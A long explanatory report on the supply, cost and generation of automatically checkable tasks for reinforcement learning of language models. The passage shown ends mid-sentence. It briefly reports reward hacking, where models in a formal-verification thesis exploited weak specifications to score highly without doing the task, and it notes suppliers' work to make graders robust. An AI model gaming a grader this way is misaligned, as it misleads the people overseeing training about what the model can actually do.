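# The Supply of Automatically Checkable Tasks for Reinforcement Learning

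## How training on checkable tasks works and how it uses them up

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use RL to turn language models, which first learn to predict text, into reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this training relies on verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check against a known answer, a test or a rule. Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with test suites came first because a computer can check them cheaply and as often as needed.

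Since 2025, researchers and commentators have disputed whether enough automatically checkable tasks exist, or whether anyone can make enough, to keep reinforcement learning growing. Some call the feared shortage the "RL data wall". In an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build tasks, describe task creation as a key bottleneck. But Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a model can train on the same maths problems many times with little loss, which would let a modest stock of tasks support a lot of training. Judging between these positions requires knowing how training uses up a task. The task itself doesn't change, but the difference between the model's good and bad attempts at it disappears.

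### One training step

A task consists of an instruction to the model and a grader (also called a "verifier" in papers), which is the program or model that scores an attempt. The environment is the setting in which the model attempts the task, together with the actions it can take there.

A maths problem needs hardly any environment, since the model only writes text. In a problem used in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area times the cube of the wind's speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, and the model has to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one, 12.8. Code repair needs a larger environment. In Barber and Denain's example, it consists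 of a snapshot of a code repository from when some tests failed, an operating system, and tools for working on the code. The model is told to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests.

At the start of each training step, the software draws a batch of tasks. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, drew 32 at a time. The current model then makes several complete attempts (called "rollouts") at each task, choosing its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The number of attempts per task is called the group size. Baroian and Berger used a group size of 16, so each step took 512 attempts.

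Suppose two attempts in a group of eight at the sail problem arrive at 12.8. The grader scores those two 1 and the other six 0, so the group average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in most of the experiments below, subtracts this average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the successes and −0.25 for the failures. It then adjusts the weights to make every token (word fragment) in a successful attempt more probable and every token in a failed one less probable, in proportion to those numbers. Tan and colleagues used a version that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which would give +1.73 and −0.58 here.

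The code repair task works the same way, except that an attempt may contain dozens of actions, such as opening files, editing them and running the program. The grader still returns one score at the end, so the update reinforces every step of a successful attempt equally, including the pointless ones. The software normally discards the attempts after the update because they came from a slightly older version of the model, but it can reuse the tasks.

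### When a task stops teaching

If all eight attempts succeed, the average is 1, and if all eight fail, it is 0. In both cases every difference from the average is zero, so the compute used on the eight attempts produces no signal for updating the weights. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this the "zero-advantage trap" in *MagicBeanStalk*. A usable task is therefore one that the current model solves on some attempts and fails on others.

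This applies beyond GRPO. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2% the score carries about a seventh of a bit, and a score that is certain in advance carries none. Baroian and Berger derive a similar curve for the expected squared size of the weight update, which is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that succeed. That product peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to about a thirteenth of the peak at p = 0.02.

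The chance that a group of K attempts comes out mixed follows from elementary probability. All K succeed with probability p^K and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

| Pass rate p | Mixed group, K = 8 | Mixed group, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |
| 0.002 | 1.6% | 12% |

At p = 0.02, going from 8 attempts to 64 takes eight times the compute and raises the chance of a mixed group a little less than fivefold. The larger group therefore produces fewer mixed groups per attempt, but it uses fewer tasks for each mixed group. A lab with tasks to spare would do better to draw new ones and make eight attempts at each, whereas a lab short of tasks might well make 64. Barber and Denain's interviewees apparently work near this pass rate, since several wanted a pass rate of at least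 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The formula is symmetrical, so a task with a 98% pass rate is as poor a choice for training as one with a 2% pass rate. Training uses a task up as the model gets better at it, because the task's pass rate climbs through the useful middle range until every attempt succeeds. One interviewee would drop a task at around 70%. Meanwhile, some tasks that the model could never solve before become solvable, which adds to the stock of useful tasks. The size of that stock therefore depends on the particular model at a given moment. Whether it shrinks depends on how many harder tasks are available.

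### How much of the open stock is left

Few problems in the public maths collections give a useful training signal. For *MagicBeanStalk*, which appeared in October 2026, Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 problems from four open sources and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Only 12.2% of the problems gave mixed results. The model solved more than four fifths of the collection every time and failed all eight attempts on 6.3%, so roughly 88% of the problems gave no signal. That leaves about 9,500 usable problems and a reserve of about 4,900 unsolved ones, some of which may have incorrect reference answers.

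Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate, though. A model with a true pass rate of 2% on a problem will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time. Lu and colleagues took about 1,250 problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight at a 16,000-token limit and drew eight new attempts at each. The model solved 9.5% of them at least once. The 88% figure therefore applies to groups of eight, and larger groups would lower it.

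The figure also applies to only one model and one length limit. On the 15,470 problems that a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, did not solve every time, switching to gpt-oss-120b moved 32.3% to a different class (never solved, mixed or always solved), though some of that movement must be due to chance. Raising gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, because many of those problems had only needed more tokens.

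The other measurement used a broader collection of tasks and a much smaller model. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, January 2026) examined a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 tasks in maths, code, logic, science and instruction following. About 25% of those tasks, or some 34,000, still gave it mixed results, yet another 1,100 GPU-hours on the same collection added only 0.63 percentage points in maths, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. A mixed group is evidently necessary for learning from a task but doesn't guarantee much progress.

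The same researchers then applied the recipe to a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It levelled off after about 300 steps, whereas the 1.5B model had kept improving for over 2,000. A further 156 steps on the same tasks lowered the 4B model's score by 1.29 points in maths and 1.52 in science, and raised it by 0.43 in coding. When the researchers mixed in new tasks they had made from internet text, the model resumed improving in all three areas. This is fairly good evidence that the training method still worked and that the model had exhausted the original tasks. Both research groups were presenting ways of making tasks, so they had an interest in finding a shortage, but counts of passes and failures leave little room for interpretation.

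### Stretching a stock

There are several ways to get more out of the tasks one has. They differ mainly in what they cost.

Larger groups make harder tasks usable. Tan and colleagues compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7B models and found that 32 gave the best results for a given number of distinct problems. For a given amount of compute, small groups did better on small budgets and large groups on large ones, as the arithmetic above would suggest. In an extreme case, *CoScale-RL* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 50 correct solutions from a larger model to a hard problem about a 24-sided polygon, until the 1.5B model succeeded about 2% of the time. It then ran RL on that problem alone in groups of 512. At that success rate, a group of 512 holds about ten successes on average and almost always contains both successes and failures. The pass rate rose above 80%.

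Longer attempts help because a model may need more room to finish, but the grader still returns only one score per attempt, so each score takes more compute. The Oxford Martin Initiative's essay estimates that long mathematical reasoning yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens, and guesses that software tasks that would take a person an hour and a half yield less than one bit per million. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) call a lack of human-made material "external" scarcity and a lack of attempts, or of length per attempt, "internal" scarcity. Bigger groups and longer attempts use more compute to relieve external scarcity.

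Filtering does the reverse. It adds no tasks, but it stops the software from wasting attempts on dead ones. In *MagicBeanStalk*, training gpt-oss-120b on the full collection raised its average over eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, and training on the usable part alone raised it by 5.8. That comparison held the model to 16,000 tokens per answer, the limit it had trained under. With 32,000 tokens the filtered model scored 3.9 points below the original, so part of what it had learned may have been to finish sooner. (On a separate set of 47 harder competition problems it stayed ahead at both limits.)

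The easiest remedy is to reuse the same tasks, though the results on reuse look contradictory at first. Tan and colleagues ran the most systematic test, on models from the Qwen2.5 family. They fixed the total amount of training and varied how often problems were repeated, from many problems seen once to a small subset seen 100 times. Repeating problems up to 25 times caused no significant loss on held-out problems. At 100 repetitions the model overfitted, learning the particular problems at the expense of new ones. Taken at face value, this means 10,000 problems seen 25 times each could train a model about as well as 250,000 problems seen once.

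Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only the sail question, and its score on MATH500, a standard 500-problem test, rose from 36.0% to about 74%, roughly what it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems. The gain probably has more to do with the model than with the value of one problem. The stored answer is slightly wrong, since the correct speed is about 12.7, which the untrained model usually gave. Training therefore partly rewarded a rounding error, yet general maths scores still rose. Some of the gain came from fixing the format of answers. When the researchers removed the reward and kept only a term in the training objective that encourages varied output, the score still rose by 27.4 points. Baroian and Berger saw misleading gains in the same model family and warn against relying on it as the only test bed.

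Other models in the same study gained less. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%. The number of different problems mattered for a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. Its average score over six benchmarks rose by 6.9 points with one problem, 9.4 with four and 10.5 with sixteen.

Baroian and Berger tried a more selective kind of reuse on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They kept a list of problems with pass rates between 25% and 75% and reused each one up to 15 times, with new attempts each time. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first, but the two later converged. They attribute this to an overly aggressive setting, but it may also be that reuse speeds up learning from a stock of problems without adding much to what a model can learn from it.

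Repeated training on the same tasks fails most clearly when the tasks require a model to act over many steps. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes RL on 363 such tasks with eight attempts each. A second pass through the tasks brought no improvement, and a third made the model worse. The paper suggests that more varied tasks would help more than further passes. However, the model had already been fine-tuned on successful solutions to the same 363 tasks, so they were not new to it when RL began.

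Repetition also gives a model more chances to find flaws in a grader. Max Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, trained models to write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs met a specification. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting specifications too weak to rule out empty solutions. Scoring high in this way, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. Tasks with such flaws are included when the supply is counted, but have to be removed later.

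### From open models to the frontier

Tan and colleagues' 25 passes and the 88% in *MagicBeanStalk* can be reconciled. The Qwen2.5 models were far from exhausting their problems. Even the largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved only about 61% of comparable held-out problems after training, so many tasks presumably kept producing both correct and incorrect attempts from one pass to the next. A model that solves four fifths of a collection on all eight attempts gains nothing from seeing those problems again, even if repetition does no harm. Reuse gets more training out of the usable tasks, but a stronger model starts with fewer of them.

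The arithmetic of mixed groups applies to frontier models as much as to small ones, but the percentages do not carry over. Frontier labs train on private tasks as well as public ones, so an open maths collection that gpt-oss-120b has largely mastered is a poor guide to how many usable tasks they have. It is also uncertain whether the safe number of repetitions carries over. Tan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to mathematics and to dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) of at most 72 billion parameters, and they found that training on maths barely improved performance on code or science. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected growth in coding, office workflows and longer tasks. The only evidence here on reusing tasks of that kind is the one run on 363 tasks, and its result points in the opposite direction from Tan and colleagues' findings.

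## How many tasks larger training runs would need, and what they cost

The number of tasks a lab needs depends on how much RL it wants to run. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing faster than total training compute. OpenAI had apparently used ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. He cited an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a comparable model, used 6 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations) of RL compute. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that scale in about seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was rising about fourfold a year.

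He also warned that growth might stall sooner if developers struggled to find, write or generate enough varied problems. He didn't estimate how many suitable problems there were, and nobody seems to have published such a count since. There is an estimate of how much work a much larger run would require, and a few developers have given figures for the tasks they have used.

### Mechanize's estimate

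The estimate came a month later, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments. They measured training sets by task-time, the time a person would need to do all the tasks. They wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, those would take a person 50,000 hours, or just under six years of work around the clock. A run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, comparable to what frontier labs use for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), would be a thousand times larger and would need about 6,000 years of task-time. They gave 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude.

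Mechanize compares the work in these tasks with the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V, about 10,000 years each. But those are presumably working years of about 2,000 hours, while Mechanize counts 8,760 hours per year, so the tasks would involve as much work as four or five such projects.

The thousandfold step follows from a simple relation, which *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) writes as

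B = K × M × N,

where B is the total number of attempts, K the number of passes through the data, M the number of tasks and N the group size. Multiplying B by the compute per attempt gives the compute for the run. If K, N and the compute per attempt stay the same, a thousand times the compute requires a thousand times the tasks. Measuring in hours also allows for longer tasks, provided that a task which takes a person ten times as long also takes the model ten times as much compute. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that future runs may use different group sizes and numbers of passes.

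### Checking the estimate against DeepSeek's figures

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, later added details of the training to its paper. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which may be part of the 17,000, so the total is 80,000 to 88,000. This excludes 66,000 general prompts, which were scored by reward models. The paper gives 600,000 as the number of worked solutions that DeepSeek collected for supervised fine-tuning, where one problem could supply several. Mechanize seems to have mistaken these solutions for RL tasks.

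With 88,000 tasks and nothing else changed, the requirement falls from 6,000 years to about 840. But the compute figure is also too high. It comes from an estimate by Ege Erdil, one of the three Mechanize authors, that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens. Most of the RL compute went into R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone. Its training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Even if every attempt had reached the token limit, R1-Zero would have generated only about 0.2 trillion tokens. At Erdil's ratio of compute to tokens, that is at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so reaching 6 × 10^26 FLOP would require at least a ten-thousandfold increase.

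DeepSeek's GPU-hours suggest a smaller correction. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP using the method Josh You used to convert Nvidia's hours for a similar model. The number of tasks is uncertain too. DeepSeek describes the 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each, as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek lists 88,000.

| Tasks in the DeepSeek run | RL compute in FLOP | Task-time for a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
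|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (Mechanize) | 6 × 10^23 | 5,700 years |
| 88,000 | 6 × 10^23 | 840 years |
| 88,000 | 1.1 × 10^23 (from GPU-hours) | 4,600 years |
| 88,000 | 6 × 10^22 (from token limits) | 8,400 years |
| 208,000 | 6 × 10^22 (from token limits) | 20,000 years |

The errors in Mechanize's two inputs largely cancel, so 10,000 years survives as an order of magnitude, mostly by luck.

The figure of five minutes per task is a guess. R1's hardest maths problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, while someone who knows the subject might answer a multiple-choice science question in one minute. Doubling the average time per task would double the requirement.

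The number of passes over the tasks and the group size could matter more. R1-Zero made 1.6 passes by DeepSeek's count, and Tan and colleagues found no significant loss in performance at up to 25. Making 25 passes would cut the number of tasks needed about sixteenfold, and raising the group size from DeepSeek's 16 to 64 would cut it by another factor of four. Together, these changes would reduce Mechanize's 6,000 years to about 100.

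Larger groups reduce the number of tasks needed but use more compute. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), groups of 5 and 64 reached similar peaks on school-level maths problems, but groups of 5 needed only a fraction of the compute. Repeated passes brought no benefit in the one experiment on long agent tasks, the kind that labs are moving towards. So 100 years looks far too optimistic, though 10,000 years could easily be several times too high.

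### How many tasks developers report using

Disclosed training sets are tiny by comparison. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used 85,267 agent tasks, in which the model works with tools over several steps:

| Type of task | Number |
|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 |
| Fixing code in real repositories | 24,667 |
| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 |
| General tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments | 4,417 |

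DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts, close to the threshold that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. The count of agent tasks excludes ordinary maths, contest programming and logic, on which DeepSeek also trained the model. Even if the agent tasks took a person an hour each on average, they would total less than ten years of task-time.

The number of repository tasks has tripled from the 8,000 bug fixes used for R1. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) likewise put the output of automated pipelines for coding tasks in the tens of thousands.

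Sets of expert-written tasks are smaller still. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to produce training data, reported in September 2026 that it had used 1,928 tasks to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. Mercor has an interest in that result, but the result suggests that about 2,000 well-chosen tasks can noticeably improve a large model at a particular kind of work. Mechanize's figure of 10,000 years is for a run as large as pre-training that produces broad abilities.

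### What it costs to train on a task

The same three Mechanize researchers also estimated what a lab should be willing to pay for a task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, started from the compute that training on it would use:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480.

If a lab uses the task in five runs, including experiments, the total cost is $2,400. The 500,000 tokens were a projection for the following year, based on the researchers' experience that attempts at frontier tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens and Epoch AI's finding that lengths were growing fivefold a year. The $15 was xAI's price for output from its Grok 4 model, which the researchers treated as the income a lab gives up when it trains instead of serving customers.

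They argue that compute and tasks complement each other, so a lab that spends $2,400 on compute for a $100 task wastes most of the compute. In August 2025, they therefore forecast that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

Mechanize sells such tasks, and several of the inputs tend to raise its estimate. The researchers attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, which used 16. With 16 attempts, the cost would be $120 per run and $600 over five runs, although 64 is still realistic for hard tasks, where successes are rare. List prices also include a markup. If compute costs a third as much, and the average task takes 100,000 tokens because the training mix contains many smaller tasks, then 64 attempts cost $32 and five runs cost $160, a fifteenth of Mechanize's figure. That figure is probably much too high for the average task, but it may be about right,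 or even low, for the hardest software tasks, where an attempt can use millions of tokens.

The argument from complementarity shows that spending almost nothing on tasks would be a mistake, but it doesn't show that a lab should spend about as much on tasks as on compute. The right split depends on how much a better task improves the model, which Mechanize doesn't estimate. A lab can also buy more compute from an established industry, while high-quality tasks take skilled people time to make.

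### Market prices

Most people Barber and Denain asked about prices in early 2026 put a task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could reach $20,000, but rarely did. The top of the usual range is just short of the "few thousand dollars" in Mechanize's forecast, with roughly half the year gone. A task in that range cost a lab between a twelfth and five sixths as much as the $2,400 of compute. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

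Environments can cost extra. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging application Slack. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, and a lab can reuse it for later models. A $20,000 website copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

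Much of a task's price goes to checking it. The interviewees' first concern was reward hacking, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. If no attempt succeeds, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Buyers also want a smooth range of difficulty and tasks that draw on common skills, so they can't judge each task in isolation. Suppliers said they could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't handing it to a language model. One founder said the only thing keeping the company from earning more was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

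A sudden thousandfold increase in orders would therefore probably push prices above today's range, at least for a while. But Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, probably to turn environments into a commodity and bring prices down. They also believe that OpenAI is building its own team partly to avoid suppliers' margins.

### The price of a very large run

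Neither Mechanize nor Epoch AI has multiplied the task-time estimate by these prices. Doing so gives only a rough total cost, but it shows how much that cost depends on task length. Mechanize's estimate of 6,000 years is about 50 million hours.

| What the tasks have to cover | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million hours, in five-minute tasks | 600 million | $120 billion | $1.2 trillion |
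| 50 million hours, in eight-hour tasks | 6.25 million | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $1 billion of compute at $480 per task | 2.1 million | $0.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

Nobody would pay $200 for a five-minute maths problem, so the first row mainly shows that a lab can't fill a run of this size with short tasks written by hand. An eight-hour task probably costs near the top of the price range or more, because its maker has to confirm that it can be solved and build a grader for a day's work.

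The $1 billion in the last row would pay for a run of nearly the same size as the other two. Josh You gives a cost of $6 million for the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's base model, and at that rate 6 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.2 billion. The same amount would pay for 2.5 million tasks at $480 each, and they would total 50 million hours if each took a person 20 hours on average. If compute costs a third of the list price, the money covers 7.5 million tasks, and the average drops to just under seven hours. Mechanize's two estimates are therefore compatible if frontier tasks take a person roughly one to three working days. A lab could also spread the cost over later runs, as long as the tasks remain usable.

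### What labs spend

Labs have considered spending sums that approach several billion dollars on training data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Spent entirely on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million. Barber and Denain compare this spending with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. The two figures come from different companies, and research compute covers much more than RL, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a leading lab could double its spending on tasks without much effect on its total budget. The supply of tasks seems to be limited more by the difficulty of making good ones quickly than by their price.

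Code may already be scarce. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying defunct start-ups just for their private code repositories, from which they can make new environments.

Chinese labs appear to spend far less. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk cites an August 2026 Forbes report that the six largest together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That averages about $83 million per lab. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

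### The 2025 forecast in hindsight

Josh You expected RL compute to catch up with total training compute within about a year if the pace from o1 to o3 continued. The companies for which figures exist didn't keep up that pace. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on R1, around 5% of what it had spent on pre-training the base model. By December 2025 the share was more than 10%, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. OpenAI may have gone much further, since Kourabi and Patel credit post-training and RL for all the progress of its flagship models over 18 months, but OpenAI doesn't publish comparable figures.

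A shortage of tasks could explain the slower growth, but so could a shortage of chips or of experience with large RL runs. DeepSeek found that its results kept improving as it spent more on RL, and it expected further gains from spending more. Progress in general has also continued, with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, still reaching new highs in November 2026. But the index also reflects better pre-training and algorithms, so a lab could be running short of tasks while its scores continued to rise.

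## Ways of making more tasks

A task is only as good as its grader, and much of the work of making tasks goes into getting the grader right. The methods below differ mainly in whether the right answer comes from an expert, an existing program, a mathematical rule, a textbook or another model.

### Writing tasks by hand

An expert who writes a task describes a piece of work, sets up the files or application it needs, and writes a grader. Supervising the experts and checking their tasks limits output more than the writing does, and one founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while growing was the main bottleneck. Writers also need a sense of where current models fail. One researcher thought the best candidates were probably people who had created benchmarks that others use, which is a small group.

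Environments have quality problems too. A lab researcher complained that people get a model to write a quick copy of a website, which is usually too buggy to train on. Companies could build more faithful copies of their own products, and some work with labs. But Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

The output of hand-written tasks also grows only as fast as the workforce. Mechanize's 50 million hours of task-time is equivalent to 6.25 million eight-hour tasks. At one working day to write and check each task, producing them would take about 25,000 person-years.

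### Copying and breaking existing software

Mechanize proposes replication training. Barnett and colleagues would give a model a detailed specification and have it write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The existing program supplies the right output for any input, so nobody has to work it out. They would start with command-line tools for obscure encryption algorithms and move on to websites, professional software and games. Rebuilding a 10,000-line tool would train a model to follow long instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes and keep going through work that might take a person a month.

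Writing the tests takes the most work. Two programs can give the same output on a thousand inputs and differ on the next, so someone has to choose inputs that reach the rare cases. With a game or a website, someone also has to decide which differences matter. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests take substantial engineering, and that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly. They also doubt that the method would teach management or planning outside software. Their article is a forecast and contains no training results.

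Breaking software takes less work than rebuilding it. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Jiaxin Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SWE-smith, which takes a code repository whose tests pass and alters the code until a test fails. The model has to repair the code, and the repository's own tests check the repair. One repository can yield hundreds of tasks this way because its developers have already written the code and the tests. But most of these tasks are no larger than fixing a bug, and the tests catch only what the developers thought to test.

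### Generating tasks with a program

In procedural generation, one hand-written program produces many tasks by varying its parameters. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 such programs, each with its own grader. One produces lists of numbers for the model to sort without running code, and the grader checks the answer with an ordinary sorting program. Another differentiates a formula and gives the model the result to integrate, so the grader has the answer before the model starts. A third produces Sudoku puzzles, and its grader only checks that the solution follows the rules.

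The programs also adjust the difficulty. Sorting starts with the shortest lists, and when the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest level so far, the program adds a harder level. The program eventually removes old levels.

Zeng and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model that had stopped improving on its 136,000 old tasks. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the old training added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute.

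A program can generate endless tasks, but Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALER* that these share the same few templates and the same ways of going wrong, so learning can level off once the model has mastered them. A model that can sort 50 numbers probably has little left to learn from sorting 60. The subject matter is narrow too. When Lu and colleagues tested the RLVE-trained model for *Golden Goose*, they found large gains in maths but a gain of only 0.62 points in science. It is hard to see how a short program could generate good questions about medicine or economics.

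The number of different task-generating programs is therefore what matters, and models can write these programs too. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight programs for each of about 100 topics, and 418 passed the checks. With the total number of tasks held constant, training on tasks from more programs gave better results. Xu and colleagues started from 4,973 programming problems and turned them into 2,739 task generators, using the existing solutions to produce the right answers.

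Combining programs is another way to get variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) started from 300 programs and chained them wherever the output of one had the right type to be the input of another. If one step reverses a list and the next adds up every second number, the grader can run both to get the correct result. The model may have to work through the steps in order, or it may get the starting value, the final value and a shuffled set of steps, and have to find an order that connects them. In the hardest version, the set includes steps that don't belong.

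| Model | Before RL | RL on single programs | RL on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |

These are averages over six benchmarks, and both kinds of training used the same number of tasks and steps. In a test on a smaller model, combinations of 50 programs did about as well as 300 programs used singly. Combining programs can therefore reduce the number needed, but the comparison doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. Chained tasks are also harder, and the single ones may have been too easy for a 14B model. Chaining list operations also can't produce tasks in unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

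### Turning text into multiple-choice questions

Textbooks and forums contain plenty of chemistry, but few answers that a program can check. In *Golden Goose*, Lu and colleagues turn text like this into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 removes several important reasoning steps from a passage and writes wrong alternatives in the same style. The model being trained picks the missing steps from nine options, and the grader only compares its choice with the original. The method produced over 700,000 tasks from mathematical proofs, university textbooks and programming problems without tests.

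The format needed some tuning. When the model had to write the missing passage itself, it tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch, and more than 83% of the maths tasks never produced a success. When it had three options to choose from, most tasks were too easy because it could rule out the wrong options by spotting their flaws.

With nine options, about 70% of the tasks were usable for the 1.5B model, compared with 25% of its old ones. This comparison makes the new tasks look better than they are, because a model guessing at random among nine options would get a mix of right and wrong answers on 85% of tasks if it attempted each one 16 times. Such a mix is therefore much weaker evidence that a task is useful here than in ordinary maths.

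The training results are better evidence, since most of the benchmarks were not multiple choice. Over 1,100 GPU-hours, adding the new tasks raised the 1.5B model's scores by 2.71 points in maths, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science, while the same amount of training on the old tasks alone added less than a point in each. The 4B model that had levelled off gained 2.27 points on average with the new tasks and lost 0.79 without them.

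Lu and colleagues also used web pages to make 180,000 tasks in cybersecurity, a field that had no open tasks of this kind. Training a 4B model on them for 100 steps raised its average score on three benchmarks by 4.44 points, though more than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice benchmark.

The *Golden Goose* tasks may not suit stronger models as well. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on the tasks as released, and its maths average rose by only 1.9 points. They hadn't filtered the tasks for that model, so a fresh set might do better.

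### Growing new problems from hard ones

The problems that a model always fails show which kinds of reasoning it lacks. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues took 98 maths problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed on every attempt. Before the model tried each problem again, they showed it the worked solution to one easier, related problem. Its average success rate on the original problems rose from zero to 46.9%.

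Their method builds training tasks out of such easier problems:

1. A strong model solves the hard problem, and the software keeps the solution only if it reaches the known answer.
2. The strong model splits the problem into at most three easier ones, and may split those again. A split survives only if seeing the worked parts helps a weaker model with the whole.
3. The strong model writes new, harder versions of the smallest parts and recombines them, following the structure of the original.
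4. The software keeps the resulting problems that the model in training sometimes solves and sometimes fails, provided that at least one correct attempt fits within the token limit.

The method produced usable new tasks from 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. Simply asking a strong model for variations worked for 43.8% of the problems, and many of those variations were shallow.

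Training on the new problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average over eight maths benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8 with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. The gains were much smaller, or turned into losses, when Lu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens:

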